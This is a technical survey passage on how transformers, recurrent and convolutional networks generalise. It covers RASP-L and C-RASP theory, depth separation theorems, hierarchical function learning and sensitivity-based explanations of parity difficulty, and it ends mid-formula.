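Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, made a prediction about these answers using RASP-L, a version of RASP restricted to operations they expected transformers to learn easily. Ordinary values in RASP-L are whole numbers that fit in eight bits. A program can compare positions or step to the next or previous one, but it can't halve a position or add two positions together. Similar limits on counts rule out the test for oddness. RASP-L also adds the option to aggregate by taking the largest or smallest value instead of the average.

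They conjecture that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a simple RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs. The conjecture is based on a simple model of learning, a form of Occam's razor with RASP-L as the description language, in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data.

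Four tasks with short programs went well:

- **Counting** from one given number to another: models trained on sequences of 60 or more were nearly perfect up to 150.
- **Finding the most common token**: models trained on at most 10 tokens still had a median accuracy of 50% at 60 tokens.
- **Copying a string without repeated tokens**: models trained on up to 40 tokens were perfect at 50.
- **Sorting**: models trained on 35 or more tokens did well at 50.

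Transformers did poorly on three tasks that have no short RASP program. On parity and addition, accuracy was no better than chance once the inputs were five tokens longer than in training. Transformers also failed to copy strings made up of only two symbols. When every token is different, a network can copy by finding the current token in the original and writing the token after it. When tokens repeat, there are many matches, so the network has to keep track of exact positions.

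These results alone are weak evidence. Zhou and colleagues knew which tasks transformers found hard when they chose RASP-L's restrictions, and they counted a task as hard if they couldn't write a simple program for it. The tests in which they rewrote a task to give it a shorter program are more convincing because they checked new predictions of the conjecture.

For parity, they labelled every bit and had the network write out the label of each 1, followed by a plus or minus sign for the parity so far, so that each new sign depended only on the one before. Every model trained on strings of up to 40 bits was perfectly accurate on strings of 50. When the network wrote down the sum modulo 10 instead, it didn't generalise to longer strings, so extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

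Labelling the digits and writing the answer from right to left made addition easier, because each carry is available when the network computes the next digit. Most models trained this way on more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers with the longest possible carries. Addition in the usual order needs a much longer RASP program, and models trained on it failed on these sums until the training data included many long carries.

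The clearest comparison between languages used strings of 20 bits, where the answer was 1 only if every bit was 1. During training, the last five bits were always 1. A learner that prefers polynomials of the lowest degree would ignore those five bits, because they never vary, and would get half of the test cases wrong when a 0 appeared among them. In RASP-L, the shortest program searches the whole string for a 0, and leaving out five positions would make it longer. The transformer got every test case right. Zhou and colleagues say that the result doesn't hold for plain fully connected networks, so the two architectures learn different rules from the same examples.

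### A version with proofs

Failing to find a RASP-L program doesn't prove that none exists, and RASP-L isn't defined precisely enough to allow such a proof. C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, is defined more precisely. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes it as the standard formalism for transformers that generate text.

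Each line of a C-RASP program gives every position either a truth value or a count. A line can count the positions so far that meet a condition, add or subtract two counts, or compare them. For example, a string of brackets is balanced if it has equally many left and right brackets and no position where the right brackets so far outnumber the left ones. To check the second condition, the program counts positions that it identified using earlier counts, so it has depth two.

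In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a form of the conjecture for an idealised learner. The learner is given the correct output for every input up to length n/2. It chooses a transformer that fits all of them while keeping the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights close to the minimum. If a C-RASP program computes the target function, the chosen transformer is correct on inputs up to length n for every sufficiently large n.

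The proof relies on the size limit, which leaves only finitely many possible algorithms. Every wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so once n/2 exceeds all of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

Huang and colleagues also proved that some tasks have no C-RASP program. A C-RASP program can pass information from the first half of a string to the second only through a fixed number of counts and a few nearby tokens. A count up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and a count up to a million takes about 20. But specifying an arbitrary million-bit string takes a million bits, so no program can copy arbitrary strings of every length.

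| Question about a string | Finite-state machine | C-RASP | C-RASP with repeating position marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of ones odd? | two states | no program | no program |
| Is a string made up only of a's even in length? | two states | no program | short program |
| Is the last letter other than e a b? | two states | no program | no program |
| Are there more a's than b's? | no fixed number of states | one comparison | one comparison |

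To test the theory, they used 17 languages that finite-state machines can recognise. They found C-RASP programs, some using position marks, for 13 and proved that the other four had none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols succeeded on the 13 and failed on the four at lengths of 101 to 150. For each task, the researchers tried different settings until a model worked on lengths up to 100, so a success shows only that some setting works. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same split, across several random starting points, with training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500.

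### One more layer for each block

The depth of a C-RASP program also predicts how many layers a task needs. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves that transformers with k layers recognise exactly the languages that C-RASP programs of depth k define. The result covers transformers that round all their numbers except inside attention. A program's length instead affects the width needed. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), a width of about twice the number of lines is enough.

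They then proved that each additional layer makes new functions possible. Their example is recognising strings with exactly k alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as aabbba for k = 3. Programs of depth one depend only on the total counts and the last letter, so they can't tell aabb, which has two blocks, from abab, which has four. Recognising k blocks requires depth k, whereas a finite-state machine needs only one more state for each additional block.

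In the experiments, the network received the beginning of a valid string and predicted which letters could come next. This task is slightly easier, and in theory k layers can handle k + 2 blocks. One layer scored 100% on three blocks and 22% on four, and three layers scored 100% on five and 37% on six. Deep networks matched the theory less well. Ten layers scored only 62% on twelve blocks, so training didn't always find a solution even when the architecture could express one.

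### Bounded parity

Parity restricted to strings with at most 50 ones looks like a counterexample to the conjecture. Transformers fail to generalise on it, even though a C-RASP program can compute it by checking whether the number of ones is 0, 2, 4, and so on up to 50.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, attribute the failure to the length of the program. The program that checks for more than 50 ones has to include the number 50, which takes six binary digits, while the parity program has 26 separate cases. If the limit on the number of ones rises from 50 to 5,000, the counting program grows by seven digits and the parity program by 2,475 cases. They proved that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the length of the program. This bound is a modest power of the limit for the counting task but exponential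 in the limit for parity.

This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that parity needs so many examples. In their experiments, though, transformers generalised almost perfectly on counting and failed on bounded parity. They also proved that bounded parity has no program nearly as short as the one for counting. The theory therefore depends on description length, since having a program isn't enough for generalisation if the program is long.

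It covers only two restricted versions of C-RASP. For the full language, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable formula gives the length the training strings need to be. With such a formula, a computer could decide whether any two C-RASP programs always agree by testing them on all strings up to that length, but no algorithm can decide this. The guarantee from Huang and colleagues therefore holds for sufficiently long training strings, but in general nobody can calculate how long that is.

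### The choice of operations

The length of a program depends on which operations the language includes. Some of these choices matter little. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) leaves conditionals, maximum and minimum out of C-RASP because programmers can build them from the other operations without adding depth. Including them would shorten some programs but would not let the language express any new functions. Adding a test for whether a number is odd would matter more, because parity would then have a program of two or three lines.

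A proof that C-RASP matches a certain kind of transformer justifies leaving this test out. But the match depends on how the network rounds its numbers. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) places C-RASP between transformers with finite precision and those with infinite precision. A transformer that rounds everything, including the sums inside attention, matches one of the restricted versions of C-RASP that Zetzsche and colleagues studied. That version can compare a count with a fixed number but not with another count, so it has a program for "more than 50 ones" but not for majority.

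None of these languages describes everything transformers do. Zhou and colleagues point out that RASP is badly suited to some numerical methods that transformers can learn, such as fitting a line to examples in the prompt. The evidence for RASP as a transformer's description language comes almost entirely from small networks and tasks with exact rules.

### What trained transformers contain

Zhou and colleagues didn't claim that trained transformers contain anything like a compiled program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn. It argues that a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations, so no single short program stands out until training has something to improve. Its theory also predicts that some ordinary transformers can learn the parity of all the bits, even though that task has no short RASP-L program.

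Some evidence does support the idea that training finds short programs when it succeeds, at least in small models. Zhou and colleagues gave their counting models random sequences that no correct count would produce. The models still almost always added 1 to the last number, as the counting program would, but they sometimes stopped too early. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote each trained transformer as an equivalent but very large RASP program, then intervened on its parts to find a small piece that was enough to reproduce the transformer's behaviour. In small transformers that generalised to longer inputs, this piece was often a simple, readable program.

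### Positions, loops and written steps

The even-length question in the table has no program in plain C-RASP, but it becomes easy when the network can tell odd positions from even ones. The position signal that designers add to a transformer is therefore part of its language. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) finds a similar dependence in C\*-RASP, an extension of C-RASP. Programs have a guarantee without any position signal unless they use relative positions, in which case the transformer must receive a separate signal for each position. The type of signal also matters in practice, as Zhou and colleagues' models generalised less well with rotary encodings, a common alternative that rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

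Writing out intermediate steps changes the language more, because the text works as a memory and each new token gives the network another pass through its layers. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) has the model write each step of a computation as an edited copy of the previous step. It proves that a restricted RASP program can simulate most Turing machines this way, provided no long run of tokens appears twice.

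Loops inside the network have a similar effect. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) adds repetition to RASP-L, which allows short programs for parity, addition and copying. It reports that transformers with repeated layers generalised better to longer inputs than its baselines. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) finds that repetition helps transformers keep track of a changing state only when the inputs and positions are suitably formatted. Even then, accuracy falls to near chance on much longer sequences.

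## Depth and hierarchically composed functions

In C-RASP, recognising one more alternating block takes one more layer. Similar theorems, called depth separations, hold for ordinary networks. Each gives a function that a deep network can compute with few units but that a shallow network can't even approximate without exponentially many.

Shallow networks also have codes for these functions, so depth mainly changes how long the codes are. A network with a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units, and *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) proves that two hidden layers can reproduce any ReLU network exactly.

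### Folding a line in half

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) gives the best-known example, which repeatedly composes a function called the tent map with itself. The tent map rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls linearly back to 0 at x = 1. Two ReLU units compute it as 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

Feeding the output back into the same function gives a graph with two peaks. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, the first output rises from 0 to 1, so the second tent map traces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, the first output falls back to 0, and the second map traces another tent. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks, so k copies give 2^(k−1) peaks and 2^k straight pieces. Twenty copies need 40 units and give 1,048,576 pieces. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds only one bend, so the same number of pieces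 needs 1,048,575 units.

Even a rough approximation by a shallow network needs nearly as many units as an exact copy. Telgarsky counts how many stretches of a graph lie above or below the height 1/2. A network with N ReLU units in L layers has at most 2(2N/L)^L such stretches, so extra units raise the base while extra layers raise the exponent. The repeated tent map keeps crossing 1/2 while a function with few stretches stays on one side, so that function is on the wrong side about half the time. In one case of the resulting theorem, a network with 16,008 layers and 24,012 units computes a function that no ReLU network with at most 20 layers and about a million units can match to within an average error of 1/64. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version in which the deep network's depth grows with the square of the shallow network's depth instead of the cube.

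Every copy of the tent map uses the same weights, so a very short program describes the whole network. The function is therefore simple for a universal computer and a deep network, but extremely complex for a shallow network.

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, studied functions that depend on the input's distance from a central point. They found that a network with two hidden layers can compute these functions with a moderate number of units, but with one hidden layer the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

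The repeated tent map is an unusual function to want to learn because it changes so quickly. After 20 copies its slope is about a million, so changing x by one millionth can move the output from 0 to 1. (Random deep tanh networks can be similarly erratic, but random ReLU networks are not.) Separations for better-behaved functions are hard to prove. According to *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021), proving that no compact network of some fixed depth of six or more can approximate such a function would also prove new limits on circuits made of threshold gates. The natural-proofs barrier is a known obstacle to proofs of that kind. We therefore don't know how much a tenth or a hundredth layer reduces the network size needed for ordinary functions.

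### Functions built as a tree

Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Learning Functions*, started from functions that look more like everyday tasks, in which small parts combine into larger ones. With eight inputs, such a function could be

f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

This is a binary tree with seven parts, each a function of only two numbers. Suppose the parts are smooth, with m bounded derivatives, and the network's error must stay below ε everywhere. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) prove in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* that a shallow network with n inputs needs about ε^(−n/m) units, while a deep network wired as the same tree needs about (n − 1)ε^(−2/m). For n = 8, m = 2 and ε = 0.1, the shallow network needs 10,000 units and the deep one 70, up to constants. For ε = 0.01, they need 100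 million and 700.

We can roughly derive these numbers by dividing the input space into a grid. With m = 2, an error of 0.1 requires dividing the range of each input into about √10 ≈ 3.2 intervals. Eight inputs then give (√10)^8 = 10,000 cells, and the shallow network needs about one unit for each. A part with two inputs has only ten cells, so the seven parts have 70 in total.

The constants can matter. If every part can double the errors in its inputs, the errors from the three levels of the tree add up to 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 times the error of a single part. Each part then has to be seven times as accurate, which takes about 70 units instead of 10. The total is then about 490 units, still far below 10,000.

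A bigger reservation is that the two figures describe different sets of functions. The shallow figure is the best possible guarantee for all smooth functions of eight variables, most of which don't have a tree structure. Poggio and colleagues argue that a shallow network can't take advantage of that structure, but the theorem doesn't prove that every tree-structured function needs 10,000 units in a shallow network. They cite other examples, including Telgarsky's, of particular functions that provably need many more units in a shallow network than in a deep one.

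### Wiring that matches the tree

The deep network gets this saving only if its wiring contains the function's tree. For example, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ are the same function with two inputs swapped, so they have the same code length in a fully connected network with independently drawn weights. But in a tree-shaped network that pairs neighbouring inputs, the first function has a short code. The second would require the first node to encode two independent numbers as one, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

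A deep fully connected network contains every tree of suitable depth, so it can represent both functions compactly, but training has to find the right connections among many others. Convolutional networks are designed on the assumption that neighbouring inputs belong together. Poggio and colleagues trained two five-layer networks with local connections on CIFAR-10, one with shared filters and one without. Both did much better than fully connected networks, which suggests that local wiring contributes more to the improvement than shared weights do.

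### Functions that training can't find

All these theorems are about which weights exist, not whether training finds them. In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) proved that gradient descent can fail on exactly the functions for which depth reduces the required network size the most.

Their main example is the Cantor set. Its construction removes the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After n steps, 2^n intervals remain. The network has to separate points in these intervals from points in the gaps. A deep network can fold the two halves of the set on top of each other, much as the tent map does, and then process them as one. For n = 40, a network with 81 layers of ten units is enough.

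Whether training works depends on where the examples from the gaps lie. If many come from the large early gaps, even a shallow network gets most of them right. If they all come from the gaps removed in the last step, a shallow network does hardly better than guessing, and the deep network can't start learning. After 37 steps, the remaining intervals have a total length of about three ten-millionths, so a network with random weights almost certainly has no bends inside them. Its output is then a straight line across each interval, and because the two classes balance out there, no small change in the weights reduces the average error. For the 81-layer network, the theorem gives a probability of at least 99% that the average gradient is exactly zero at the start.

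Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that this holds in general, so that gradient descent will fail on deep networks whenever shallow ones do essentially no better than chance. Their experiments used a two-dimensional version with five levels and 50,000 training examples. When the gap examples were spread evenly over the levels, deeper networks did better than shallow ones, and wide five-layer networks made almost no errors. Accuracy fell sharply as more of these examples moved to the finest level. On another fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, the spread of examples over the levels made no difference for wide networks, perhaps because five levels of it are fairly easy.

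The repeated tent map has the same problem. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) shows that standard algorithms can't learn a classifier based on it, even with networks deep enough to represent it.

Shallow networks can also represent good solutions that ordinary training misses. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013) trained networks with one hidden layer to imitate deep ones on speech sounds and CIFAR-10. The shallow networks reached accuracies that only deep networks had reached before, so on these tasks depth may have helped mostly by making training easier.

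### How many examples a hierarchy takes

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied learning directly with artificial data from the random hierarchy model, a tree of random rules. Each class label can turn into any of m groups of s features, each of these features into any of m groups of s smaller features, and so on for L levels. (Here m is the number of alternatives, not derivatives.) The result is a string of d = s^L symbols, from which the network has to recover the label. The m groups that stand for the same feature are synonyms, and no group stands for two different features.

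With n_c classes, deep networks needed about

P* = n_c m^L

training examples, whereas two-layer networks needed a sizeable fraction of all the data the rules can generate,

P_max = n_c m^((d−1)/(s−1)).

With eight classes, eight synonyms, pairs of features and three levels, P* is 4,096 and P_max is about 16.8 million. The researchers tested two-layer networks only on two-level data, so the comparison at three levels relies on the formula.

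Deep networks can learn from so few examples because synonyms have the same statistical relationship to the label. If one group of symbols appears slightly more often in class 3 than in class 5, so do its synonyms. On average, m^L/(mv) of the possible choices within a class lead to a given group, where v is the number of different features at each level. Because the rules are random, the group's frequency varies between classes by roughly one over the square root of that number. A training set of P examples contains about P/(n_c mv) cases of each group in each class, so the sampling error is about one over the square root of that count. The differences between classes become detectable when the sampling error has shrunk to their size, at P = n_c m^L. The trained networks started to treat synonyms alike at about this training set size.

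When Cagnetta and colleagues changed the rules so that every group was equally common in every class, deep convolutional networks stayed near chance accuracy, even when they were trained on more than 90% of all possible examples and their connections matched the tree. Parity is the smallest case of this altered task. Like the fine Cantor set, it has a compact deep solution, but getting only the lowest level right does not improve performance.

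Deep fully connected networks also learned the original task efficiently, so the wiring doesn't have to match the tree in advance. But even a matching network needed vast amounts of data when training barely changed its inner layers. This advantage of depth comes from learning new features, and an approximation based on infinitely wide networks may not capture it.

Architecture still affects how quickly a network improves with more data. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025), Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues trained networks to predict the last symbol of such strings. Convolutional networks improved faster than transformers, as the paper's theory predicted, because local connections and shared weights give them access to stronger correlations.

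Two papers from 2026 prove parts of this account. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, prove that a convolutional network trained one layer at a time can learn the random hierarchy model from roughly m^L examples, under mild conditions on the rules. Their network groups the symbols exactly as the tree does. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples remains a conjecture.

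Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, prove both halves for a different task. The inputs are d numbers, each 1 or −1, so a product of inputs gives the parity of the number of minus signs. With d = 8, the target is a weighted sum of the products of neighbouring pairs, the products of the two groups of four, and the product of all eight. A deep network can learn the pair products first, multiply them to get the products of four, and multiply those to get the product of all eight. The number of levels grows only with log₂ d. Parity of all the inputs is hard to learn by itself, but this target also includes the smaller products, which the network can learn first and build on.

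They also prove that networks with a fixed number of layers can't approximate these targets if their activation functions are smooth, their width grows only polynomially and their weights stay small. The limit on the weights is essential because, without it, one hidden layer can compute the parity of d inputs with about d units, by adding the inputs and applying a zigzag function to the total. The target is a weighted sum of d − 1 such parities. The deep network learns through a special layer-by-layer procedure, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary training. The theorem is compatible with the conjecture from Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, since a shallow network can still learn the pairs and do better than chance.

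### Whether everything computable is a sparse composition

Tomaso Poggio, one of the researchers behind the tree theorems, argues that depth suits nearly every task worth learning. He starts from the claim that any function a computer can evaluate in a reasonable time is compositionally sparse, meaning that it consists of a manageable number of parts with only a few inputs each. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), including Poggio, prove this in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*. At each step, a Turing machine changes a memory cell based on a few symbols and its internal state. Laying all the steps out side by side gives a circuit of small gates, and the number of gates is at most polynomial in the running time. In *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, Poggio (2025) then replaces each gate with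 a few units to get a deep network of similar size.

If real tasks are efficiently computable, then compact deep networks exist for all of them. But the depth of these networks can grow with the running time, whereas practical networks have a fixed number of layers. Efficient computability is also too common to explain which tasks networks learn well, since even parity and pseudorandom functions are efficiently computable. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee a network can learn a function efficiently from examples.

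The theorem also doesn't determine which intermediate parts a network will compute. The product of eight inputs can be broken down into seven two-input multiplications in 135,135 ways, counting every binary tree that has the inputs as its leaves. One network could compute x₁x₂ as an intermediate step and another x₁x₅, and both would get the same final answer with the same number of multiplications. Danhofer and colleagues list the choice between decompositions as an open question and suggest that the architecture, the training process and the data may influence it.

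The data can determine which decomposition the network learns when the intermediate parts are detectable from the answers. In the task from Ren, Wang and Lee, the target contains x₁x₂ and not x₁x₅, so the examples reveal the pairing. Written intermediate steps also reveal the decomposition, and Danhofer and colleagues show that any efficiently computable function becomes learnable given training data for each part of one decomposition. Whoever writes the steps then chooses the parts. When the examples contain only final answers and the parts can't be detected from them, the architecture and training process determine the decomposition, if the network learns the function at all. In the random hierarchy model, the data reveal the tree, but Ren, Dandi and colleagues point out that input-label pairs generally can't determine the exact rules, and their network learns substitutes that work equally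 well.

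## Sequence-learning experiments: transformers, recurrent and convolutional networks compared

To compare the inductive biases of different architectures, experimenters train each network on the same examples, which fit more than one rule, then test it on inputs where the rules give different answers. Zhou and colleagues did this with strings whose last five bits were always 1. In *What They Do When in Doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) often used only one training example.

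One study compared LSTMs with and without attention, convolutional networks and transformers on tasks where the network reads one sequence and writes another. The networks were small, with one layer for reading and one for writing. Each design was trained 100 times, starting from different random weights.

### Code length from successive predictions

One measure of a network's preference for a rule is the share of runs that follow the rule on every test input. But this share is zero for a network that nearly always follows the rule but makes a few mistakes in every run. Kharitonov and Chaabouni therefore also measured the length of the code needed to encode each rule's answers using the network.

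Suppose a sender knows all the inputs and answers, and a receiver knows only the inputs. Both have identical copies of the untrained network. The sender transmits the answers to the training examples, and both train their copies on them. The network now gives each possible answer to the next input some probability p, so the sender can transmit the right one in −log₂ p bits. Both then retrain with that answer included, which keeps their copies identical, and go on to the next input. The total is

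L = c − [log₂ p₁(y₂) + log₂ p₂(y₃) + … + log₂ p_(k−1)(y_k)],

where y_t is the t-th set of answers sent and p_(t−1) is its probability under the network trained on everything before it. The constant c is the cost of the training answers. It is the same for every rule, so it drops out of comparisons.

Running the procedure once with each rule's answers gives each rule a code length. If the network gives one rule's first three test answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, their total code length is about 1.2 bits. For another rule, probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 give about 11 bits. A rule has a short code if the network predicts its answers well straight away or learns to after a few more examples.

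If a learner updated by Bayes' rule, these code lengths would add up to −log₂ of the prior probability of the whole set of answers, which is the kind of code length obtained from random networks. A network trained by gradient descent only approximates such a learner, so this measure also includes the effects of training.

### What networks learn from one example

In the first task, the only training example paired an input of 40 a's with an output of 40 b's. A network could learn to write one b for each a, or to write 40 b's whatever the input. All 100 LSTMs without attention and 99 of the 100 with it learned to count. For the LSTM without attention, the counting answers took 0.01 bits to encode on average and the fixed answer took 141. Nearly all the convolutional networks and transformers memorised the fixed answer.

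The LSTMs' preference depended on the length of the example. With 10 a's and 10 b's, none of the LSTMs learned to count perfectly, and the fixed answer had the shorter code.

The second task had twice as many b's as a's, so the rule could be to double the number of a's, add a fixed number to it, or repeat the memorised answer. Of the LSTMs without attention, 95% learned to add 10 when trained on 10 a's and 20 b's, but 94% learned to double when trained on 20 a's and 40 b's. This fits a description language in which adding a number takes more bits as the number grows, while doubling always takes the same number of bits. The other two architectures memorised the answer again.

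The third task used strings such as aaaabaaaa, with the answer b. "Output the middle symbol" and "output the fifth symbol" both fit these strings, but they give different answers when the test strings have more or fewer symbols on each side. Every convolutional network followed the fifth-symbol rule. Sixty-nine percent of the transformers followed the middle-symbol rule, as did 30% of the LSTMs with attention and 5% of those without. The other LSTMs and transformers followed neither rule perfectly, but the code lengths still show a preference. For the LSTM without attention, the code length was 45 bits for the middle-symbol rule and 89 for the fifth-symbol rule.

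Kharitonov and Chaabouni call the middle rule hierarchical, because the string is nested like brackets within brackets, and the other rule linear. A network can also find the middle by comparing distances from the two ends, so following the middle rule is weak evidence that it builds anything like a tree.

The last task gave the network 40 symbols with a translation for each, plus a word, "thrice", that tripled the translation of the next symbol. Training showed "thrice" with only 36 of the symbols. When it preceded one of the other four, 75% of the convolutional networks tripled the translation, while 82% of the transformers wrote it once. Lengthening the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol, reversed the transformer's preference. But changing the number of layers, the width or the embedding length reversed a preference in only 3 of 136 settings.

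### Which verb moves to the front

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, used the same design for English grammar. A speaker turns "the cat does scratch" into a question by moving "does" to the front. The rule could be to move the main verb's auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") or the first auxiliary in the sentence. For "the cat that doesn't purr does scratch", the first rule gives "does the cat that doesn't purr scratch?" and the second gives "doesn't the cat that purr does scratch?" In training, the networks copied some sentences of this kind unchanged but were never shown one turned into a question.

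LSTMs almost always moved the first auxiliary. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a close relative of the LSTM, moved the main one in a median of 78% of cases over 100 runs with one type of attention, 17% with another and 1% with none. A GRU keeps every number in its state between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's memory cell has no limit and can hold a running count. Counting words tracks their positions, which makes a rule about the first auxiliary easier to express.

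McCoy and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a limit to the LSTM's memory cell and removing the GRU's usual limit. The LSTM then moved the main auxiliary in 43% of cases instead of 5%, and the GRU did so in 54% instead of 78%. This small design difference shifted both architectures in the expected direction, and it's probably also part of the reason LSTMs learned to count from one example.

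Only networks wired according to each sentence's correct grammatical tree chose the hierarchical rule both on this task and on a second one, which changed verbs from past to present tense. Marking the tree with brackets in the input was not enough to produce this result. Results also varied widely between runs of the same design. The simplest recurrent network, with one type of attention, moved the main auxiliary from 17% to 90% of the time, depending on its random starting point.

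The LSTM's preference here is the opposite of the one Kharitonov and Chaabouni found. They attribute the difference to dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. They switched off half the units, while McCoy and colleagues switched off a tenth. But when Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained without dropout, their LSTMs had no significant preference, so dropout alone doesn't explain the strong linear preference on English questions. The tasks are also very different.

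### Longer training and different sentences

In early tests, transformers learned the linear rule too. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, showed that those experiments had stopped training too soon. Training usually stops once accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences levels off. At that point, their transformers moved the main auxiliary in fewer than 40% of the test questions. With much longer training, the average rose to about 80%, and several runs were nearly perfect. Networks of intermediate depth did best, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely switched to the hierarchical rule.

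A transformer might therefore find the linear rule sooner without that rule being simpler for it in any lasting sense. A test at a single point in training can't distinguish a rule that is learned quickly from one that is simpler in that lasting sense.

The other sentences in the training data also matter. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the transformer and the question examples fixed and varied only the sentences the transformer had to copy. When none of these sentences had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "the cat that doesn't purr does scratch", all 50 runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all of them had one, the transformers strongly favoured that rule. With some mixtures, the runs that settled on a rule split between the hierarchical and linear rules, so the random starting point decided the outcome.

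DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, found that the preference for hierarchical or linear rules also differs between tasks. A standard transformer favoured the hierarchical rule for forming German questions and turning active sentences into passive ones, but the linear rule for changing tense. For English questions, it usually began with the right auxiliary but was more likely to write the full sentence given by the linear rule than the one given by the hierarchical rule.

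They then replaced one attention layer with a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits nested clauses. The best version simultaneously tracks many possible sequences of storing and removing items. It produced the entire correct English question 32% of the time, compared with typically 0% for earlier networks. It still favoured the linear rule for tense.

### Parity of all the bits or of a few

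Grammar experiments don't show which general property makes a rule simple for a given architecture. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, tested sensitivity as a candidate. They drew random weights for transformers and LSTMs and measured the sensitivity of the resulting functions, mostly on strings of 20 bits. When the weights were widely spread, transformers computed far less sensitive functions than LSTMs. With the smaller initial weights used in practice, both computed functions of low sensitivity, though the transformers' were still somewhat less sensitive.

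The transformers again computed less sensitive functions after training. The researchers trained both architectures on 1,000 randomly labeled strings of 40 bits until the networks made no errors. The labels contained no pattern, so the networks' answers on other strings came from their own bias.

They then compared two kinds of parity on 40-bit strings, with 30,000 training examples. LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers struggled even to fit the training data. Transformers did better on the parity of four particular bits, which they learned even with up to 20% of the training labels wrong. On that task, LSTMs memorised the training examples and did little better than guessing on new ones.

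No single measure of program length gives both the LSTM's ranking, in which parity of all 40 bits is simpler than parity of four of them, and the transformer's, which is the reverse. In a language with parity built in, the sparse version takes about 16 more bits to describe, because there are 91,390 ways to choose four bits out of 40. A finite-state machine needs two states for full parity but can need dozens for the sparse version, because it also has to track its position in the string. Both languages give the LSTM's ranking. Sensitivity gives the transformer's, since it is 40 for full parity and 4 for the sparse version.

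Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the bias towards low sensitivity may be related to the transformer's success on sparse parity but doesn't directly account for it, and that they don't know why LSTMs overfit. The contrast also has limits, since both architectures learned both functions on strings of up to 20 bits, and transformers failed on the parity of five bits out of 100.

### Why sensitive functions are fragile in a transformer

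Parity is a short RASP program, so program length can't explain why transformers find it hard. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to the shape of the loss (the training error as a function of the weights). The loss is flat around some solutions, where small changes to the weights do little harm, and sharp around others, where small changes ruin the answers.

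Attention takes weighted averages, so if a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 bits, flipping one of them moves the average by only a hundredth. That flip reverses the parity, so a network computing parity has to magnify the small change. It can do this with large weights or through layer normalisation, which magnifies differences strongly when the numbers in a layer are nearly equal. With layer normalisation, a slight change to the weights alters how nearly equal the numbers are, and the output then usually stops responding to single bits.

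To measure sharpness, Hahn and Rofin add a small random change to the weights and average the squared change in the output. They prove that for a sufficiently wide transformer with outputs of 1 and −1, as the strings get longer,

sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity)/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with width),

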